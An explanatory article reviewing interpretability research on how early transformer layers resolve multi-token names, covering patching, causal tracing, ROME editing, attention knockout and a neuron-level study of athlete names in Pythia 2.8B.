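# How early transformer layers resolve names and process syntax: evidence from patching and decoding experiments

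## Tokens, layers and two ways of looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all such models are transformers, which turn the text into a sequence of vectors, pass the sequence through a stack of similar layers (a dozen in small models, a hundred or so in large ones) and output a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training sets the numbers in each layer, and researchers run experiments to find out what the layer does with them. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

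A language model receives "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a string of fragments, several of which have nothing to do with Diana, yet it can complete sentences about her correctly. Somewhere in the model's layers, the fragments come to stand for one person. This is called entity resolution, and it applies to places and things as well as people. Much of the evidence suggests that it happens in the early layers, along with the processing of simpler grammar. To judge that evidence, readers need to know how a layer works and how experimenters can examine or change it.

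### From text to hidden states

A model reads text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text using a list of tokens that stays fixed once training begins. The list is usually based on frequency counts, not a dictionary, so the splits often ignore meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama-2-7b, a Meta model with about 32,000 tokens on its list. "Northeastern" becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and "Hawaii" is two tokens with a capital letter but four without. Larger and newer models also split names this way. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Even tokens that are real words may mislead, since neither "Neil" nor "Young" alone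 points to a Canadian singer.

Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table and that is the same wherever the token occurs. The layers then revise it. The vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer is the hidden state at that position and layer. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the hidden state of position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

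$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention and $m$ that of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both contributions are additions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew attention to what follows from this: a hidden state is a running sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have written, and whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer actively removes it. They named the running sum the residual stream.

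Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights, which add up to one, over the positions it can read from. It then transforms the hidden states at those positions, takes their weighted average and adds the result to the hidden state at the original position.

An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds what the layer adds when a detector fires. In "Neil Young", only attention can bring information about "Neil" to the position of "Young". This reading suggests that an MLP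 at that position can then respond to the pair.

In these models, a mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero, so each position reads only from itself and earlier ones. The hidden states at "Space" are therefore identical, at every layer, in "The Space Needle" and "The Space Station". A name can be fully resolved only at its last token or later, so Geva and colleagues concentrate on that token, the only position within the name that can read all of it. Feucht and colleagues allow that a model may resolve "The Eiffel Tower" earlier, after "The", "E" and "iff", because so little else begins that way. This would be a good guess based on frequency and context, which "Space" alone does not allow.

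The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the final position, the last token of the prompt. It multiplies this hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In "Neil Young was born in", only attention can carry the information assembled at "Young" to "in", where the model makes its prediction.

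### Decoding a hidden state

One family of experiments tries to read a model's hidden states without changing the model. The oldest tool is the probe, a small classifier that is usually just a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. The experimenter runs the model on many texts, stores the hidden states from one layer, labels each with the property of interest, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, trained a separate probe for each layer of Llama-2-7b and each of several offsets. One probe was trained to predict the current token from the hidden state, another the token before it, and so on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when it identified many properties present in hidden states, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

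A probe for parts of speech may score well because it memorised during its own training that "table" is a noun, in which case its accuracy is little evidence about the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which each word type is given a random label and the probe is trained to predict those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, it is memorising.

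The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the stack and applies the unembedding that the model reserves for the end:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, x_i^{\ell})$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a list of vocabulary tokens with probabilities, roughly what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. The idea comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Unfortunately it works worst in the layers that matter for names. On a sample passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model of 32 layers, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which proposes a trained correction for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) treats the failure in early layers as well established.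 So a meaningless readout at layer 4 is no evidence that a name is still unresolved there. The information may well be present in a form that the unembedding does not fit.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a decoder that works better on early layers. It copies a hidden state into a separate prompt that makes the model put the state's content into words.

### Changing a hidden state

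In the other family of experiments, researchers change the model's computation and observe the effect on its output. The main method is activation patching, which copies a hidden state, or the output of a single component, from one run of the model into another. For example, researchers could run a hypothetical 32-layer model on two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". Each prompt has five tokens, and only the fourth differs. The prompts need the same length because patching copies between matching positions. The score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo" at the final position.

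1. Run the France prompt (the clean run) and save its hidden states. The score is +6.
2. Run the Japan prompt (the corrupted run). The score is −4.
3. Run the Japan prompt again, but once layer 5 has finished, overwrite the hidden state at "Japan" with the one saved at "France". Layers 6 to 32 carry on from there as usual. The score is now +5.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the outcome as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

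$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{5-(-4)}{6-(-4)} = 0.9$$

A share of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a share of 1 that it brought back the whole of the clean behaviour. The experimenter then repeats the third step for other layers and positions, with results that might look like this:

| Hidden state copied | Score | Share restored |
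|---|---|---|
| Country name, after layer 5 | +5 | 0.9 |
| Country name, after layer 16 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Country name, after layer 28 | −4 | 0 |
| Final position, after layer 5 | −3.5 | 0.05 |
| Final position, after layer 28 | +6 | 1 |

A high share in the early layers, such as the 0.9 at layer 5, shows only that the difference between the two prompts is still at the country name, where it entered. It doesn't prove that the model has worked out by then which country it is dealing with. Patching the embedding, before any layer had run, would have given a share of exactly 1, because the prompts differ nowhere else. The fall in the share at the country name and the rise at the final position are more informative, because they show that the transfer happens somewhere between layers 5 and 28.

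For names of several tokens, a better test uses two names that end in the same token. Suppose the prompts begin with "Diana Ross" and "Bob Ross", each two tokens long, and we patch only "Ross". The two "Ross" embeddings are identical, so patching there gives a share of 0. If the share has risen by layer 6, attention must have carried information about the first name to the "Ross" position. A further experiment is needed to tell whether the model has by then combined the two parts into a representation of the singer or the painter, or whether the vector only contains both parts separately.

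The conclusion a patching result supports depends on the direction of the patch, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains. Copying clean states into a corrupted run, as above, tests whether a state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs that state. A positive result in either test concerns only what differs between the two prompts. The France and Japan pair therefore cannot locate the states that indicate that the question is about capitals or that the text is in English, since both prompts share these features.

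Negative results are even weaker evidence. If the output needs two components together, restoring either one alone does nothing, and both look irrelevant. If either component is enough, breaking one does nothing because the other still works. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an example of the second case, in which backup attention heads take over when an experimenter disables the usual head. They also cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. A null result therefore means that the state was not enough by itself or that the model could manage without it, and does not show that the information was absent.

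Patching can also give a misleading positive. In the example, a patch that broke the model and left "Paris" and "Tokyo" with equal logits would have a score of 0, which the formula would convert to a share of 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logits separately. The method of corruption also affects the results. Some experimenters add random noise to the name's embeddings instead of swapping in another name. When Zhang and Nanda tried both on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise gave a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, and swapped names gave a peak between a fifth and a half as high. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in ordinary use, and they recommend swapping names.

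Ablation is cruder than patching. Researchers replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts, and see what the model then gets wrong. Zero is not inherently a neutral value inside a model, so the average is slightly safer, but either replacement can produce states unlike any that occur when the model runs normally.

Geva and colleagues devised a more selective intervention, attention knockout. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$ at some layer, they set the corresponding entry of that layer's mask to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. Everything else runs as before. They usually block a window of neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 (48 layers) and five in GPT-J (28 layers). Patching can show where information is, and knockout shows which path it takes. If the model loses the answer when "Young" can no longer attend to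 "Neil" in the first layers, it needed that connection. If the answer survives, the information may have taken another path.

### Why readable does not mean used

Information is decodable if an experimenter can read it out of a hidden state, and causally used if altering it changes the model's output. Information can be decodable without being used, because the hidden state is a running sum that keeps what a layer has written whether or not any later layer uses it. For example, after the last layer a probe may still find the singer at "Young", but nothing at "Young" can affect the next token, because no attention remains to carry it to the final position.

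Experiments also show that probes can detect information a model doesn't use and miss information it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) probed and patched a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects in an image. In the last layers, probes read the total count with over 90 per cent accuracy from the image patches containing objects, but patching the activations there had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same image patches, but patching the activations there could change the answer from one object to two, so searching with probes alone would have led to the wrong layers.

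In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that reads truth and falsehood from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the hidden state at layer 20 (of 42) into thousands of component features and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the features were ranked on one set of statements and tested on another, the first group still had a larger effect than the second, but the gap narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent.

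*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed Pythia models of six sizes through training. At every size, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly by step 1,000, the earliest point tested, but pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. A direction that works well for reading a variable can therefore work poorly for intervening on the model, though the models may have used the variable through some other direction. None of these three studies is about names, so only experiments on names can show how wide the gap between reading and intervening is for them.

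### The claim, and how to count layers

The claim under test is that early layers assemble words, names and local grammar, and that later layers then use the result. Testing it requires both kinds of experiment. Decoding can show that a name has become readable at layer 6, but showing that later layers depend on it requires a patch, an ablation or a knockout. Much of the older evidence that syntax comes early, which Ferrando and colleagues review, comes from probes on BERT. BERT reads in both directions at once, so the argument about the last token of a name does not apply to it.

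"Early" has no agreed meaning either. A workable definition is the first fifth to third of the layers, which in a 32-layer model ends somewhere between the sixth and the eleventh. Layer numbers are not quite comparable between papers. Feucht and colleagues call the embeddings layer −1 and number the 32 layers of Llama-2-7b from 0 to 31, whereas Geva and colleagues call the embeddings layer 0 and number the layers from 1. "Layer 5" is therefore the sixth layer in the first paper and the fifth in the second. A difference of one layer seldom matters in a 48-layer model, but it can when the process under study takes only three or four layers. The total number of layers matters more, because layer 10 is early in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, but near the end of GPT-2 small, which has 12.

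## Causal tracing: facts about a name gather at its last token

Interest in the last token of a name began when, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model recalls facts, such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise as the corruption.

They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", using only facts that the model knew. They added noise to the embeddings of every token in the subject (the name the fact is about), then restored one clean hidden state at a time. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

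The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27 per cent to about 8.5, a total effect that Meng and colleagues put at 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state helped most at the final position in the last layers and at the last token of the name. The first result is expected, because the model makes its prediction at that position. At the last token of the name, the average gain peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, so restoring one vector out of several hundred recovered almost half of the total effect. Meng and colleagues call layer 15 the middle of the model, but they count from 0, so it is the sixteenth of 48 layers and marks the end of the first third.

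The tokenizer splits "Space Needle" into "Space", "Need" and "le", so restoring the embedding of "le" recovers only that token. A large gain at layer 15 therefore depends on what attention and the MLPs have added at that position, not merely on the two prompts having different tokens there.

Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately to compare their contributions. Restoring the output of a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last token of the name, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They also restored hidden states while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their noisy values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states from higher layers kept most of it. A low-layer state at the last token apparently helps only because the MLPs above process it, and that processing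 is complete by the higher layers.

For some names, the decisive token was not the last one. It was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the model relied mainly on the title "Madame". Because "Windows" is enough to suggest Microsoft and "Madame" is enough to suggest France, the model may never have resolved these names, and a correct answer doesn't prove that it did.

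### The objection from editing

Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in these layers store the facts, and they tried to confirm this by changing one. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is the vector entering that matrix at the last token of the name. The value $v$ is an output that would make the model place the Space Needle in, say, Paris. ROME then computes a new matrix $\hat{W}$ for which

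$$\hat{W}k = v$$

while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. The edits carried over to rewordings best when they targeted the last token of the name in the middle layers, much where tracing had pointed.

That agreement holds only for averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers) knew. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual place for edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

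ROME's success score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer but the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation. Wang and Veitch (2025) give another reason for doubt in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, with an example in which the best possible edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the whole model.

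So a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stores a fact at the edited layer, and ROME does not confirm the storage claim. The tracing result still holds, and Hase and colleagues accept that tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact and that it revealed the role of the name's last token. Entity resolution concerns this flow of information, regardless of which matrix holds "Seattle".

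### The objection from noise

Zhang and Nanda's finding that the MLP peak shrinks when another name replaces the noise is more serious because it bears directly on tracing. They suspected that noise disrupts the model and tested this on a different task in GPT-2 small (12 layers). In sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads find "Mary" and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" 58 per cent of their attention. With noise added to the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, giving 26 per cent to one and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention repaired the output fully after a name swap but only partly after noise.

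They do not conclude that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks it was swapping that gave the sharper peak. For names, though, two further choices turned out to affect the picture. One is the score. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers of GPT-2 XL and compared the last token of the name with its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio, scored by probability | Ratio, scored by logit difference |
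|---|---|---|
| Another name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A ratio below 1 means the middle tokens together had the larger effect. The last token had the larger effect in three of the four cases, but how much larger depends heavily on the score.

The other choice is the window, or how many layers to restore at once. Restoring several MLPs together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their individual effects. The layers may work together, or the window may keep corrupted information out. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in LLaDA-8B, a 32-layer model that fills in masked tokens rather than writing left to right. With windows of ten layers, the MLPs had one peak in layers 0 to 8 and another in layers 18 to 25. With single layers, no MLP in either range had an effect above about 0.03, and only the attention of layer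 0 stood out, at 0.23. The second peak was an artefact of the windows, and the early layers could restore the answer only as a block.

The exact layer of a peak is even less reliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Both prompts open with the same three words, so in a model that reads from left to right, the clean hidden states at "Tower" are identical. The four-layer shift must come from the words that follow or from chance variation in the noise. The peak layer also depended on what the prompt asked for in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), which traced knowledge of rules in GPT-J. At the last subject token, the effect peaked in layers 2 to 4 for a rule's formula or description,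 and in layers 13 to 15 for concrete instances of the rule.

The evidence for the last token is therefore stronger than the evidence for a particular layer. The 8.7-point gain came from restoring single hidden states, so restoring windows of layers cannot explain it. The last token also usually still has the largest effect when the name is replaced with another name instead of being corrupted with noise. But the peak at layer 15 does not establish the layer at which GPT-2 XL resolves a name.

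### From name to answer in three steps

Geva and colleagues also traced facts to the name's last token, but used attention knockout, which needs no noise. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 queries that the model answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They then blocked attention from the prompt's final position to chosen earlier positions, over a window of layers at a time.

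Cutting off the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Cutting off the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. Part of the 60 per cent drop occurred because these models depend on the first token of a text, whatever it is. When Geva and colleagues left that token connected, the largest drop was 40 per cent.

They also cut off every token of the name but one. GPT-2 XL usually kept its answer if the remaining token was the last, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent if it was the first or second-to-last. This is better evidence for the last token's role than tracing, because the name is intact and the test changes only what information the final position can access.

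From these and further experiments, Geva and colleagues put together an account in three steps:

1. Early layers add information about the subject to the last token of its name. They call this subject enrichment.
2. The relation, here "is owned by", reaches the final position.
3. Attention in the upper layers extracts from the enriched name the one attribute that the relation asks for.

To measure enrichment, they applied the logit lens to the last token of the name and took the 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens. The "attributes rate" is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the average of the name's embeddings.

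They then looked for the source of this information by setting the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs to zero at the last token of the name and reading the result at layer 40. Zeroing early MLPs lowered the attributes rate by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30 per cent. Attention still has to bring in the earlier parts of the name, but when ten layers are zeroed it can do so in the other thirty before layer 40.

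The logit lens reads early layers badly, so the attributes rate could rise partly because the readout improves in later layers. The MLP test avoids this problem because it always measures the rate at layer 40 and changes only where the damage is applied. A high attributes rate shows that the enriched state represents the right topic, but not that it represents the right individual. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, layer 40 gave "NHL", "Hockey", "Canucks" and "Oilers", which would fit many other players.

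The model uses the information that early layers add at a name, which is also decodable, at least in these two models. In 68 per cent of the queries to GPT-2 XL, the attention output at the final position had the answer as its top token in at least one layer. At the name, the same answer ranked around 1,000th on average, so attention selected it from many candidates. When Geva and colleagues made attention read the name's states from early layers instead, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

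### Other models

Both of these models are old and belong to the GPT family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing with noise on 17 models, using 100 facts for each. The early layers at the last token of the name mattered in every model. Early MLPs dominated in most GPT and Llama models, but early attention also had a large effect in Qwen models and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen.

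Their other tests agree only in part. When Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, blocking early attention did serious damage in most Qwen models and, unlike other Llama models, in Llama-3.2-3B. When they held single layers to their noisy outputs in Qwen-2.5-1.5B (28 layers), the most important attention layer accounted for 8 per cent of the effect and the most important MLP layer for 84 per cent. They attribute the low attention figure to the mildness of this method, since attention can route information around one blocked layer. A cautious reading is that early MLPs matter in nearly all these models and that in some, early attention does more than gather the tokens.

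The last token of a name also stands out in models that can read the whole name from any of its tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which read in both directions. All four showed an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by the MLPs. Dream started from the weights of a Qwen model and may have inherited this pattern. If LLaDA did not inherit it, information cannot gather at the last token solely because most language models let each token draw only on the tokens before it.

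### When the name reaches the final position

Geva and colleagues had found that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the name, but they did not measure the gap across models. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured it in four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. In each trial, Agarwal copied the hidden state at the final position of one prompt into the final position of another, at every second layer. The method uses real prompts rather than added noise, so the objection to noise does not apply.

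Suppose the receiving prompt is "The capital of France is". If the copied state comes from "The official language of France is" and the output changes to "French", the patch has transferred the relation. If it comes from "The capital of Japan is" and the output changes to "Tokyo", the patch has transferred the entity. The onset is the first tested layer where such transfers succeed in more than 40 per cent of cases both there and at the next tested layer. The table also gives results for a 50 per cent threshold.

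| Model | Layers | Relation onset (40%) | Relation onset (50%) | Entity onset (either) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 22 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 18 | 24 |

The relation came first in every model and at all four thresholds Agarwal tried, from 20 to 50 per cent. The size of the gap is less certain, at 10 to 16 layers with the main threshold but only 4 to 10 with the stricter one. The gap shrinks because the relation takes hold gradually, so its onset moves later under a stricter threshold, while the entity takes over abruptly and its onset barely moves.

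"French" could also be a finished answer copied from the other prompt. To rule this out, Agarwal used "The official language of Japan is" as the source. Copying the answer would produce "Japanese", whereas transferring the relation alone would still produce "French". At the best layer in each model, the relation alone transferred in 79 to 86 per cent of cases, and the copied answer appeared in at most 11 per cent. In later layers the copied answer was more common, and the change occurred within two tested layers of the entity onset.

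To test whether the entity was missing from the model until then, Agarwal compared two patches between prompts that differed only in the entity, such as France and Japan. In the early and middle layers, copying the state at the entity's own token changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, while copying the state at the final position did so in about 2.4 per cent. The pattern reversed in the late layers, where copying the final position's state changed the answer in 88 to 97 per cent of cases and copying the entity token's state did so in 2 to 4 per cent. The reversal came at or just after the entity onset in all four models.

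Other controls make it unlikely that a general disturbance explains the transfers. Random vectors produced either kind of transfer in under 1 per cent of cases, and copying a prompt's own state back left at least 99 per cent of answers unchanged. States from unrelated prompts almost never transferred a relation, but in late layers they made the model give the unrelated prompt's answer in 92 to 97 per cent of cases. At that depth the final position seems to hold little besides the next word, so a late "entity transfer" may just be the transfer of an answer.

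Agarwal concludes that the entity is available from the earliest layers but delivered only in later ones. However, a patch at the token where the prompts differ would work even on the bare embedding, so the success rate of 90 to 100 per cent does not show that the model has resolved anything. Most of the entities are also not names in the usual sense. Two of the eight kinds of prompt concern countries, and the others ask for things such as past tenses, plurals, opposites and chemical symbols.

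All the prompts are also short templates that put the relation before the entity, as in "The plural of X is". This word order might explain some of the gap, although Geva and colleagues found the same sequence when the name came first. The experiment does show that the entity's own position continues to matter until about layer 18 of 28 in the smallest Llama model and layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. A model that resolves a name at its last token therefore has until roughly that depth to do so, well beyond the early layers.

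## Athletes' names: early MLPs as a lookup table

Tracing and knockout experiments suggest that early MLPs add facts about an entity at the last token of its name, but they don't show how an MLP could turn a few name tokens into a fact. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out neuron by neuron for one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. People's names are useful for this because they share tokens. "Adam Smith" has little to do with "Adam Driver" or "Will Smith", so a model can rarely store a fact about a person in the embedding of a single name token.

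They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers and the smallest they found that could name the sport of many athletes. The prompt gave one example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and then continued "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". From several thousand athletes, they kept about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 per cent. The full model is therefore always right on this set, while random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The set probably includes a few athletes whose sport the model guessed correctly by luck.

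### Reducing the model to five MLPs

The Google DeepMind team simplified the model one part at a time, starting at the output end, and checked how much each simplification reduced accuracy. The attention heads that write the sport at the final position mostly read from the last token of the name, and the most important is head 20 in layer 16 (they count layers from 0). From the model's weights, they calculated a linear map that describes what this head copies and how the copy changes the logits of the three sports. When they applied this map directly to the name's last token and discarded everything after it, accuracy fell only to 98 per cent. Unlike a trained probe, this map cannot have memorised the athletes, and it reads a direction that the model itself uses.

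The same readout worked much earlier. It was right for about 90 per cent of athletes after layer 6, the seventh of 32, and improved little after layer 8. Neither removing the text before the name nor replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages made much difference. With both changes, the readout scored 85 per cent after layer 6 and 94 per cent after layer 15. Ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1, however, ruined its accuracy. Attention apparently combines the parts of the name by the end of layer 1, and MLPs do nearly all the remaining processing.

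For names of two tokens, the first two layers reduce to an addition. Pythia runs the attention and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so MLP 0 receives only the token's own embedding and amounts to a second embedding table. If the attention weights are held at their averages and MLP 1 is left out, the vector that enters layer 2 at "Jordan" is

$$x = u(\text{Michael}) + v(\text{Jordan}) + c$$

where $v$ is the surname's embedding plus its MLP 0 output, $u$ is what the heads of layers 0 and 1 carry over from the first name, and $c$ is a constant. Because $u$ and $v$ are separate tables, "Duncan" as a first name differs from "Duncan" as a surname. The "effective model" that remains adds the two vectors, passes the sum through MLPs 2 to 6 and reads off the sport. It is right for 86 per cent of the two-token names.

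### Why a sum cannot identify a pair

A linear readout could recover either name from the vector $x$, but it cannot reliably recover a fact that depends on the combination. Any linear score for "plays basketball" is the sum of a number for the first name, a number for the surname, and a constant. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so their scores should be above zero. Suppose that the scores for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", who are not known players, should be zero or below. Then the first two scores must add up to more than zero and the last two to zero or less. But both totals contain the same four name numbers and two constants, so they are equal, and no linear score can meet both conditions.

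A non-linear step solves the problem. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let $M$, $T$, $J$ and $D$ be 1 when Michael, Tim, Jordan or Duncan is present and 0 otherwise:

| Name | ReLU(M + J − 1) | ReLU(T + D − 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

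Each of these neurons computes a logical AND of two tokens. (Pythia uses GELU, a smoothed ReLU that can do much the same.) Giving every known person a neuron would take a lot of neurons, and Nanda and colleagues expected the model to use superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. But sharing neurons introduces errors. A neuron's input is a linear score, so a neuron that fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also fire for Michael Duncan, Tim Jordan or both, and other neurons have to outweigh the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes explicit constructions in which ReLU networks compute many pairwise ANDs with shared neurons, which shows that this is possible but not how Pythia does it.

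### Testing two possible mechanisms

The simplest proposal the Google DeepMind team tested was single-step detokenization. Each neuron would compute an AND directly on the name tokens for some set of athletes and output all the facts the model has stored about them. Each athlete would activate many neurons, so the correct facts would add up across their outputs and the errors would cancel. One layer could do all of this, so the five MLPs would work in parallel.

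The early MLPs do not work independently of one another. Researchers cut the path from one MLP to another by replacing the first MLP's contribution to the second's input with its average. Performance dropped noticeably, especially for paths that began at MLP 2. This result alone is weak evidence, because MLP 2 might make the same fixed change to every name, such as doubling the surname's embedding. The later MLPs would then fail without that change even if they alone resolved the names.

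The team also tested nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could reproduce. If the same neurons supplied all these facts, a neuron that mattered for one should matter for the others. The team ablated the neurons of MLPs 2 to 6 one at a time at "Jordan" and compared the effects on each pair of facts. The correlations were very low, except between the years of his NBA draft and of an Olympics. This is evidence against the idea that individual neurons supply all of a person's facts at once, though the test covered only one athlete, and other neurons may have compensated for the ablated one.

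The most direct test measured where the AND arises. For a neuron's average activation $a$, the team defined the "non-linear excess" as

$$a(M, J) - a(\text{not } M, J) - a(M, \text{not } J) + a(\text{not } M, \text{not } J)$$

The excess is 0 for a neuron that only adds the two tokens, and 1 for the AND neurons in the table above. The researchers measured it just before and just after each neuron's GELU, and weighted the increase by the neuron's direct effect on head 20. For the median athlete, these increases made up only about 23 per cent of the total excess that reached the readout. Most of the neurons' direct contribution therefore seems to rely on ANDs that earlier neurons had computed. The team warn that the calculation involved many subjective choices, but its result agrees with the other two tests, and the team rejected single-step detokenization.

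In their other proposal, hash and lookup, the first MLPs would scramble each name into a vector nearly unrelated to that of any other name, even one that shares a token, and later MLPs would map the scrambled vectors to facts. Pure scrambling should produce vectors with no information about sport and should work the same way for known and unknown names, but neither prediction holds. A probe for sport, tested on athletes left out of its training, was already right about half the time on the summed tokens and improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, even at MLP 1.

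The idea that these layers break up the sum has better support. If an MLP were linear, its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would have the same midpoint as its outputs for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". On a scale where 0 means the midpoints coincide and 1 means they are as far apart as with arbitrary unknown names, most of the MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7. With their weights shuffled, they scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training has made them break up the sum more than an arbitrary non-linear layer would. All of this fits a mixed account in which early MLPs both scramble names and add some information about sport, but the team concede that this account is extremely hard to falsify.

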